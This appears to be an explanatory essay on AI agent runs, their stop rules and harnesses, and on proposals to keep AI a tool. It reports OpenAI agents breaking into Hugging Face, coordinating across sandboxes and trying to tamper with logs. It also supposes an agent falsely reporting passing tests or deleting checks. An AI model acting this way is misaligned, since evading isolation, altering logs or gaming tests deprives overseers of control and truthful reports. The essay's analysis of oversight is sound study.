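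An application can also ask for approval aloud, for instance "Shall I send the email?" A listener who says "mhmm" may mean yes, or only that they are still listening. In a conversation without turns, the software may have to work out which the listener meant before it sends the email.

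## One agent run: from the instruction to the last action

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to repair a failing test and goes to lunch. The agent works without asking for approval, and an hour later the developer finds a patch (a set of changes to the program's files) and a short message describing it. From outside, the agent looks like a compiler, because it took in an instruction and produced a patch.

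The test checks that a customer can redeem a voucher. The run takes place on 3 December 2026 and consists of seven tool calls and a closing message, so it has eight generations. The repository in the table is the shop's store of program files and their earlier versions.

| Step | What the model requests | What comes back | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the failing test | "voucher expired" | repository, clock |
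| 2 | read the test | its voucher expires on 30 November 2026 | repository |
| 3 | install a library that lets a test set its own date | the newest version | network |
| 4 | make the test run as if it were 15 November | file saved | repository |
| 5 | fetch colleagues' latest changes and run all tests | a new failure, in code that a colleague changed ten minutes ago | repository, clock, other users |
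| 6 | adapt the voucher code to that change | file saved | repository |
| 7 | run all tests again | all pass | repository, clock |

### What to add to the input

The probability of this patch depends on more than the instruction and the model. A week earlier, the test would have passed in step 1, and the same instruction would have led to a different run. To determine the probability, the input must also include the repository, the clock, everything the network returns, and every change other people make while the agent is working.

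The repository is easy to specify because version-control software gives every saved state an identifier. The rest of the input arrives during the run. One way to have all the input at the start is to give the agent a private copy of the repository, a fixed clock and no network. Somebody then has to choose the date, and if the clock is set to 15 November, the test passes and the agent finds nothing to repair. Without a network, step 3 fails unless somebody has already installed the library. The agent also never receives the colleague's change, so the developer discovers the conflict only when merging the patch into the shared code.

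The developer can instead let the run happen and record every result. This gives a complete account of the run, but only once it is over. The recording also contains results only for the requests made in that run. If the model generates a different token in a repeat run and requests another library, the recording will have no result for that request.

Besides the patch, the run leaves the library installed, so tomorrow's run may skip step 3 and use a version that is no longer the newest.

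### The run as a bounded repetition

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, describes agents in a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language in which programs are functions and every function has a declared type of input and output. For an agent, both are text. The agent's loop is a bounded repetition, written fixₙ. If e is one step of the agent and v is the text so far, it follows two rules:

fix₀ e v → v

fixₙ e v → e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v, for n > 0

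If no steps are left, the loop returns the current text. Otherwise, it runs one step and passes that step a copy of the loop with one fewer step left. The step can use the copy to continue the run, or end the run without using it.

Liu divides each step into seven phases. In step 1 of the voucher run they are:

1. Think: the model reads the text so far and writes that it wants to run the test.
2. Parse: the harness extracts the request from what the model wrote.
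3. Route: it looks up the tool that runs tests.
4. Invoke: the tool runs the test.
5. Observe: the harness turns the result into text, "voucher expired".
6. Update: it saves a summary in the agent's memory.
7. Check: it halts if the model asked to finish, and otherwise adds the result to the text and starts the next step.

In this scheme, the model finishes by calling a tool named "terminate", which returns its input unchanged. If the model calls it within n steps, the text at that point is the final result.

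The bound guarantees that the run ends within n steps, even if the model never calls "terminate". The proof is by induction. A repetition with no steps left ends at once, and if a repetition limited to n − 1 steps always ends, so does one limited to n, because it adds only one step. Liu also had a computer check this proof.

The limit on steps also limits the cost, which Liu puts at no more than n times the price of the most expensive call. With 20 steps and $0.01 per model call, that is $0.20. But each step contains a tool call as well as a model call, so if each tool call also costs $0.01, the safe figure is $0.40. Liu allows for two calls per step when comparing the limit with real runs. A research agent limited to 20 steps could therefore have made 40 calls, and it made 15. The last model call is usually the most expensive because the text grows with every step, so a budget based on the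 price of the first call would be too low.

The guarantee limits the number of steps but not how long they take, and it holds only if every model call and tool call returns. If a test in step 5 waits forever for a database, the run never reaches step 6. A harness needs a time limit for that case.

The calculus also treats a tool as a function of the request alone. But the voucher test fails in step 1 and would pass after step 4, although the request is identical. As with the lift, the tool is a function only if the old state of the world counts as input and the new state as output. This works only if nobody else changes the world between steps, whereas the colleague did so before step 5. Liu also assumes a temperature of 0, although the paper's example agent runs at 0.7. The step limit holds without this assumption, because it applies to every sequence of replies that random sampling could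 produce.

The limit also doesn't guarantee a repaired test. With a limit of four, the agent would change the date in step 4 and have no step left to run the tests. By the first rule, the run then returns its text as it stands, with the same type as a finished run. In Liu's informal overview, a repetition with zero steps returns an undefined value instead, which would at least show that the run was cut off. The changed file stays on disk in either case, because the limit stops the loop without undoing anything.

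Liu also examined 835 agent configurations from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that 483 lacked the tool that ends the run. In 300 of these, the framework (a library of ready-made agent code) ends the run in its own way. Another 95 had only a step limit, and 88 had neither. But a configuration file often doesn't describe the whole agent. When Liu checked 50 reported defects of various kinds by hand, 23 were harmless because other code supplied what the file lacked. Finding out what ends a run therefore requires reading the harness.

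### Who ends the run

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, did this for eleven agents, nearly all of them coding agents. Nine use the plain loop of calling the model, running the tools it requests and calling it again with the results. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is a harness of about 100 lines. In each round it checks its limits, sends the model all messages so far, runs the commands in the reply and adds their output to the messages. The loop stops when an exit message appears and never tests whether the task is done.

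In Aider, by contrast, the model writes its edits in one reply, and Aider applies them, looks for errors and sends any it finds back to the model, up to three times. Claude Code, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes extend the plain loop by letting one agent start others and collect their results. By default, Hermes runs up to three of these helpers at a time, each with its own budget of 50 steps, so one step of the main agent can lead to up to 150 more.

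The table lists the stop rules for nine of the agents. The entry for Claude Code is based on source code from March 2026, and most of the others are based on July versions.

| Agent | Normal end | Built-in brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex | the model ends its turn | no automatic detection of repetition |
| Gemini CLI | the model ends its turn | 100 turns; stops after five identical tool calls; a model looks for loops after 30 turns |
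| Hermes | the model replies with text only, unless a check objects | 90 steps; warns after two identical failures |
| OpenCode | the model requests no more tools | no step limit by default; asks the user after three identical calls |
| Pi | the model requests no more tools | none, by design |
| OpenHands | the run reaches the state "finished" | looks for five patterns of repetition |
| Aider | the reply ends with no errors left to correct | three rounds of correction |
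| Mini-SWE-Agent | an exit message | limits on steps, cost, time and malformed replies |

In most of these agents, the model ends the run by replying without a tool call. In the voucher run, it could do so after step 4 and write that the test now passes, without having run it. The Hermes harness guards against this by continuing the loop if the model tries to end the run after changing code files without producing fresh evidence that they work.

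OpenHands can put an outer loop around the agent's own loop. Each time the inner loop finishes, another model reads the record and judges whether the agent has reached the goal. If it hasn't, the harness sends the agent a new prompt. If the judge sends the voucher agent back twice, the inner loop finishes three times. All three rounds belong to one agent run, because the harness keeps calling the model for the task until the third round ends. The final outputs of the first two rounds are therefore intermediate results of the run. Barbaste and colleagues report that developers have called building such outer loops "loop engineering" since June 2026.

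People can change a run's length as well. Pi lets the user send new instructions during a run, and it holds other messages until the agent would otherwise stop. The instruction at the start is then only the first part of the input. OpenCode stores pending work in the message history, so a run can resume after the program crashes or restarts.

OpenHands' chat interface hides all of this from the program that calls it. The interface has the same format as OpenAI's for ordinary models, so the program sends a message and gets a reply, whether the reply took one generation or hundreds. A developer could replace a model with an agent by changing the address the program calls, and the same call would then change files as well as return text.

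### Loops that nothing stops

An agent's loop can also lack an effective stop rule. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found an example in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template for developers. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt costs money and makes the next prompt longer.

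In another project, LiteRAG, the program asks a model for a plan. If the plan is unreadable, the program ignores the error and repeats the same request until it gets a plan in the right format. This loop also has no limit on the number of attempts. Both developers evidently expected the model to produce something usable after a few tries.

Hou and colleagues built a program that looks for such loops by analyzing code without running it. The program translates projects written for eight frameworks into a common description. It then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which, and searches the graph for cycles that repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the stored text. Finally, it checks whether any limit covers the cycle, not counting exits that depend on the model's output.

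Applied to 6,549 agent projects, this produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 filtered out likely false alarms and left 74, of which the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects:

| How the loop repeats | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
| repeated tool calls | 16 |
| several agents replying to each other | 14 |
| a cycle in a fixed workflow | 9 |
| messages that lead back into the same process | 7 |
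| delegation or evaluation that starts another run | 5 |

About 0.7% of the projects were affected, but the true share is probably somewhat higher. A comparison with other methods found seven cases that the program had missed, and repeating the GPT-5.5 filter dropped up to eight of the 68. The cases are faults in code, where nothing would stop the loop if the model or tool kept giving the wrong kind of reply. They are not observations of runaway agents. The figures may not apply to the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, because none of those runs on a general-purpose agent framework.

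The frameworks do offer limits. LangChain and CrewAI can cap the number of iterations, LangGraph has a recursion limit, AutoGen has termination conditions, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. All 68 loops still lacked a strong limit on the part that repeats. Developers sometimes leave the limit out, switch it off or put it in the wrong place.

When a judge can restart the voucher agent, a limit on each inner run doesn't limit the total number of steps. If each inner run may take at most 20 steps, Liu's theorem applies to each of them, but the harness will keep starting new runs forever if the judge never accepts a result. Limiting the outer loop to five runs would cap the total at 5 × 20 = 100 steps.

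Without limits, one would have to rely on the loop settling by itself. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as the next input. With the same model, the outcome depended on the prompt. The texts settled around a stable meaning when the prompt asked for a paraphrase, but never settled when it asked for a negation. These loops contained no tools, and a tool's results could make a real agent's loop either more or less likely to settle.

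A limit also doesn't stop an agent that stays within it but makes no progress. The voucher agent could spend 20 steps changing the date back and forth. Hou and colleagues' method deliberately excludes such cases because they can't be recognised from the code alone.

### Agents that start work by themselves

So far, a person's instruction has started the run. Suppose instead that the shop schedules the agent to start at two o'clock every night, run all tests and repair what fails. On Monday night it finds a broken test and submits a patch for review. On Tuesday night it reads a colleague's objections, revises the patch and starts repairing a second test. On Wednesday night it finds the first patch approved and merges it. The first repair took three nights, and on Tuesday night the agent worked on two repairs.

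| Unit | Begins with | Ends with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| one waking | a set time or an event | the harness's last call to the model that night | unfinished work and notes from earlier nights |
| one task | the discovery of a broken test | the merged or abandoned patch | other tasks that change the same files |
| the deployment | the day the shop sets up the agent | the day the shop switches it off | nothing inside the agent, but its input is never complete while it runs |

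A single waking is the easiest unit to make closed, provided its input includes whatever the agent saved on earlier nights. Harnesses also usually apply their step limits to each waking, but such a limit can still allow many steps in total. An agent that wakes every hour and may take 20 steps each time can take 20 × 24 × 365 = 175,200 steps in a year.

With personal agents, even the start of a task is hard to find. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, on September 29. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended them to subscribers of the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on December 2. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) says that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat. *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (CBS News) lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and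 debugging computer systems among the jobs Dots do.

A Dot also looks for work without being asked. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI on how it uses Dots with Slack, a workplace chat service: "A bug appears in Slack, and dots immediately start investigating." In another of OpenAI's examples, a Dot noticed that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once the user approved.

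The Dot started that task without an instruction to write an invoice. The closest thing to an instruction was the user's decision, perhaps weeks earlier, to connect the Dot to an email account. If the task is the unit, its input includes that decision and everything the Dot has read since. This is a reason to treat the deployment as the unit when judging what the user agreed to. A deployment is reactive in the same way as an operating system.

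OpenAI places the user's control at particular actions, not at the start or end of any of these units. A Dot can only read the connected apps while it looks for work in the background, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions. The user must also approve purchases made through ChatGPT's payment feature. The person who received the invoice for approval could judge it without knowing which waking had produced it.

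### Runs that were meant to be separate

All of these units rest on the assumption that one run has no hidden influence on another. When developers arrange for agents to work together, as they often do, they at least know that the runs are connected. Nine of the eleven agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues can work with other agents.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although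 each was supposed to be isolated in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs.

Treating each run as a unit left out part of its input, the messages from other runs. Repeating one run alone with the same instruction and files would not have reproduced those messages. The smallest self-contained unit was closer to the whole group of agents than to any single run, and limiting the number of steps per agent would not have limited the group's joint project.

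### What the developer can check after lunch

Before leaving, the developer with the voucher test can choose the wording of the instruction, the step limit, and the files and websites the agent may use. Any other decisions have to wait until the run is over.

The patch is the easiest part to check, because the developer can read it line by line and reject it. The message that all tests pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent changed one of the tests in step 4. That change was reasonable, since the test contained a fixed date. But an agent could get the same message by deleting the line that checks the voucher, and only someone who reads the patch would notice.

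The patch doesn't show other effects that the developer may want to know about, such as which version of the library the agent installed, what it sent over the network and how much the run cost. For these, the developer has to trust a log. According to Greenblatt, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. Pi keeps a history that the harness only adds to, which Barbaste and colleagues regard as a complete audit trail. But Pi also runs commands with all of the user's permissions, so a command could presumably alter the history file. A log is safer on a machine that the agent can't write to.

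Some harnesses can also restore files to an earlier state. OpenCode saves a snapshot before and after each step, so the developer could return the files to their state before step 6 and keep the changes from earlier steps. Pi can rewind the conversation but not the files. Neither can take back a message that the agent has already sent.

How much these later checks matter depends on the permissions the developer gave the agent before lunch. If the agent could change only a private copy of the repository, the patch is still a proposal, and the developer decides whether to add it to the shop's program. If the agent could also publish its changes, customers may have been redeeming vouchers with the new code for half an hour.

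## Proposals to keep AI a tool, and the unit each one assumes

Several researchers have suggested building even very capable AI to supply answers, predictions or finished tasks without pursuing aims of its own, much as a coding agent that can only propose a patch leaves the decision to the developer. Their proposals differ in the unit they treat as safe, which ranges from the prediction of a single token to a complete task.

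### Karnofsky's tool: one answer

The best-known version comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, he objected that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent.

In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows a person what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. Google Maps, for instance, scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the route. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can make that step display A instead of carrying it out.

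Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already discussed such a program by email. (Jaan Tallinn is a programmer who supported the institute.) In Karnofsky's sketch, the program does three things:

- It works out from the user's request what would count as a good result.
- It predicts the result of every action on a fixed list, using a fixed data set.
- It scores the results and reports the best action.

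The unit here is one answer, which is closed because the list and the data are fixed. If more data would help, the program reports what to collect and why. Karnofsky allows a few preset ways of fetching data, such as requests to Google's API, so a model that searches the web before it answers might still qualify as a tool.

A language model writes a text rather than working through a list in this way, so the reader learns about alternatives and drawbacks only if the text mentions them. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, a person asks a tool to prevent human suffering and gets two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. The person can easily reject the first plan if the summary describes it plainly. But Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relays a warning from AI risk writer Stuart Armstrong that a summary might leave out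 the drawback people care about most, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

### Drexler's services: one task

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, treats one task as the unit. In the main example, translation, the input is a text and the output is its translation. A translation system benefits from knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it can use all of that knowledge to translate the text and needs no further aim.

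Critics worry that even a narrow goal can justify enormous means. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, in about 1990, that a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that this reasoning applies to goals without limits. If the machine only has to find the best move it can within 60 seconds on the computer it already has, planning to acquire more computers would use up part of the minute and contribute nothing to the move. Most services have limits of this kind, because customers want "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

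On this view, the unit can be as large as an agent run if the goal doesn't extend beyond the task and somebody limits the run's time and resources. Drexler also suggests solving each problem with a fixed copy of the system that keeps no memory of earlier problems. This meets the condition that a transformational unit carries nothing over to the next one. An agent that starts up every night and reads its own notes doesn't meet that condition.

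Drexler does not require a person to approve every result. A self-driving car, for example, provides a service without a person approving each turn of the wheel. Drexler expects competition to push people to give AI control of fast, tactical decisions. The pressure is weaker for strategic decisions, because more is at stake, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice.

The limits on each service don't determine what several services will do together. Drexler warns that connected services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He also sees no clear boundary between agents and other systems.

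### The simulator view: one prediction

A third argument starts from the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model predicts the next token of existing text. Whatever it predicts, the text continues as before. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls this kind of training consequence-blind. (The name is a pseudonym.)

A consequence-blind model may still plan. It may have to consider the next few moves of a chess game to predict the current one, and training also rewards forward passes for helping later ones. But this training doesn't reward a model for steering the text towards something easier to predict.

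Caspar Oesterheld described a case like this one in a comment on the post, though the numbers are invented. Half of the training texts begin with 0 and half with 1. After a 0, the next symbol is always 0. After a 1, it is one of eight equally likely symbols. A model that assigns probability p to the correct symbol has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits.

A model that gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each loses 1 bit on the first symbol. On the second, it loses nothing after a 0 and 3 bits after a 1, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives 0 a probability of 0.9 loses more on the first symbol:

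0.5 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.74 bits

Its average loss on the second symbol is still 1.5 bits, because half of the texts still begin with 1. If the model were writing its own text, starting with 0 more often would make the second symbol easier to predict. But this training never runs the model on its own text, so favoring 0 does not lower its loss.

The unit in this argument is a single prediction, and training gives the model no reason to use that prediction to influence the world. An agent can still appear when a loop turns the predictions into text. If the prompt is the first half of a swindler's letter, an accurate continuation will be an attempt to get the reader's money. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the model as a simulator and attributes the aim to the character it simulates. The post accepts that this distinction places no limit on behaviour, since a model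 that predicts power-seeking people will produce power-seeking actions.

The argument covers less of how models are trained now than it once did. The post points out that it partly fails when the training text comes from language models, because a model's output may then influence what it has to predict. The argument doesn't apply at all to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what its output leads to, sometimes over a whole agent run.

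### Scientist AI: one question

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities, such as a 0.7 probability that a certain drug lowers blood pressure. The system is meant to explain the world without acting in it or having goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to develop it.

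The unit is one question and its answer, as in Karnofsky's proposal, but the answer is a probability rather than a recommendation. Somebody else has to decide whether lower blood pressure is worth the side effects. However, a short program can turn probabilities into recommendations by requesting, for each of 1,000 possible actions, the probability that it achieves some aim, and then picking the action with the highest one.

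Bengio and colleagues also intend the system as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. As with other automatic guardrails, no person would decide whether to allow each action.

### A loop around a harmless step

In the 2011 emails, Tallinn had already raised the main objection to such proposals. He imagined a "trivial 'master' program" that repeatedly queries a question-answering system for data to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen, then sends it. Each answer is only a prediction, but the two programs together pursue a goal. Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, and Karnofsky answered that it probably would, though not definitely.

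In a less extreme case, an online bookshop uses a language model that has no tools and no memory of earlier requests. Every Monday the shop gives the model the website's current settings and the sales figures for recent weeks, and asks which one change to the website would most increase sales.

At first, the manager reads the answers. In the first week the model suggests free delivery for orders above $40, and in the second it suggests putting paperbacks on the front page. The manager agrees both times. In the third week the model suggests hiding all one- and two-star reviews, and the manager refuses because this would mislead customers.

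Now the bookshop replaces the manager with a script. Every Monday the script does the following:

1. It collects the settings and the sales figures.
2. It sends them to the model with the usual question.
3. It carries out the answer.

The model still gives the same probabilities for the same input. But in the third week the script hides the bad reviews. Suppose an employee notices and restores them, and sales fall. The next figures show the drop, so the model suggests hiding the reviews again, and the script does so. The system now works against the employee, much as a thermostat turns up the heating when somebody opens a window.

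No single answer contains a plan to resist the employee, and the model has no record of its earlier advice. It doesn't need one, because the website and the sales figures serve as its memory. Let s be the state of the shop, M(s) the model's answer and W the effect of carrying that answer out:

next s = W(s, M(s))

Even if M is closed, memoryless and certain to end, a process that repeats M can lack all three properties.

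Limiting the size of each step doesn't automatically limit the total change either. If the script may raise a price by at most 2% a week, a year of weekly increases can multiply it by 1.02⁵², or about 2.8. Limits on access hold better over repeated runs. If the script can't reach the bank account, it still won't be able to after a thousand runs, unless one of its changes gives it access.

### Inspecting, limiting or leaving out the loop

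Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the car to it. The loop is a separate piece of code, and a three-step script is far easier to inspect than billions of weights. The bookshop can restrict the script to prices and delivery charges or stop it after four weeks. It can also replace the third step with an email to the manager, which restores the original arrangement.

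Karnofsky applies the same idea to self-improvement. A tool could take part in a process that improves it for a set number of rounds and then returns a new tool. The limit on rounds ensures that the process ends, but not that a person examines the intermediate versions.

This reply is right about the model. Wiring it to the bookshop's script doesn't change it, so the objection doesn't show that it was an agent all along. But "tool" then describes an arrangement of model, program and people, and somebody has to control the whole arrangement. The bookshop can inspect its own script, but a developer who sells access to the model usually can't see what customers have built around it. The developer's assurance that the model only answers questions therefore doesn't cover the customers' scripts.

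The reply also assumes that the answer does not contain the loop. Suppose the manager asks how to keep up with competitors' prices, and the model writes a program that checks those prices every hour and adjusts the shop's own. The manager approves the program once, and it then makes up to 8,760 rounds of changes a year after the model has finished. Similarly, a compiler finishes in minutes and may produce an operating system that runs for years. A transformational unit can output a reactive system, and approving that output means approving everything the system may do later.

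Putting a person between the steps solves this only if the person understands what they approve and keeps checking. Karnofsky expects some checks to disappear, and suggests that developers collecting data could drop particular human reviews once experience has shown that the process works. Each removal may be reasonable by itself, but if developers eventually remove them all, no person is left between the model's answers.

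### Why people close the loop

Gwern's essay argues that tools will lose out to agents even if tools are safer. One argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only part of it. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, making everything else infinitely fast speeds up the process by at most

1/h

In Gwern's example, a person who causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading system limits any further speedup to a factor of two.

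If the bookshop's model takes one minute to answer and the manager takes five to check the answer, each cycle takes six minutes. An infinitely fast model would cut that to five minutes, while removing the manager would cut it to one. If a later model takes six seconds, removing the manager would make the cycle 51 times as fast, so the temptation to do so grows as models improve.

This matters more when decisions have to follow each other quickly. The bookshop changes its website once a week, so the manager's five-minute check takes about 0.05% of the time between changes and barely slows the shop down. That supports Drexler's view that competition puts less pressure on slow decisions. The same check would cause far more delay in a shop that adjusted thousands of prices every hour.

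People may also stop improving the results. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, the outcomes of games increasingly depended on human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Gwern also expects users to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

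A second argument is that acting makes a system better at answering. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also gather information that a tool lacks. The bookshop's model can only estimate from past sales whether free delivery would increase profit, while an agent could offer it to half the customers for a week and compare the results. Karnofsky's tool could recommend the same experiment, but somebody would have to approve and run it. This argument is about performance and doesn't show that agents are safer.

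Gwern points out that even Google Maps is part of a feedback loop. Many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic and so affects later directions. Routes that look best for each driver can make everybody slower. Nobody decides about the traffic as a whole, even though a person makes the final decision in every car.

For some years, events seemed to support neither side. In a 2023 discussion of *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter judged both camps "fairly wrong" because single systems had become more general than supporters of tools had expected, but were also "extremely non-agentic". The claim about agency is now out of date, because companies sell agents that work for hours and look for tasks themselves, which is the direction Gwern predicted. But products such as OpenAI's Dots still ask for human approval before sensitive actions.

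Tallinn had pointed to the same pressure in 2011, when he asked whether competing groups would try to cut the time their systems spend waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but worried more about what a person might do with a powerful tool. He called such a system enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, so keeping a person in charge protects others only to the extent that the person has good intentions.

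### Ending, goals and decisions

People who call a language model a tool may mean that its unit of work ends, that it has no goals beyond that point, or that a person decides what happens next. The table lists these claims separately for three versions of the bookshop's model and for a live interpreter, a system that translates a conversation as people speak. The entries for goals are assumptions.

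| System | The unit ends | No goals beyond its end | A person decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model whose answers the manager reads | yes | yes | yes |
| The same model wired to the script | yes | yes | no |
| Model trained on whether clients renew a contract | yes | no | yes |
| Live interpreter | only when the conversation does | yes | yes |

The script shows that the first claim doesn't imply the third. Every answer still ends with a stop token, but the script carries it out without anyone's approval.

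The first claim doesn't imply the second. Suppose a developer trains an advice model on whether clients renew their contract a year later. Each answer takes a few seconds to write, but the training favours answers that keep clients coming back, which may include advice that works well only with further advice. As with models trained on whole agent runs, this may be no more than a habit, but the answers still promote a renewal that happens long after they end.

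This also limits what Drexler's argument can show. The chess machine has no use for more computers because its goal is a good move within the minute, not simply because it stops after a minute. If its developer had trained it to win as many games as possible over the next ten years, it would still stop after each move, but a move that helped it gain computers might serve its goal. A deadline only limits how long a system runs, so to judge what its answers are for, one has to know how far ahead its training measured success.

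Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A length cap is enough to show that an answer will end. The bookshop can read its script to find out whether a person decides what follows. But it can't tell from the script or the length of the answers whether the model's training rewarded effects beyond each answer. For that, it depends on what the developer discloses and on tests of how the model behaves.
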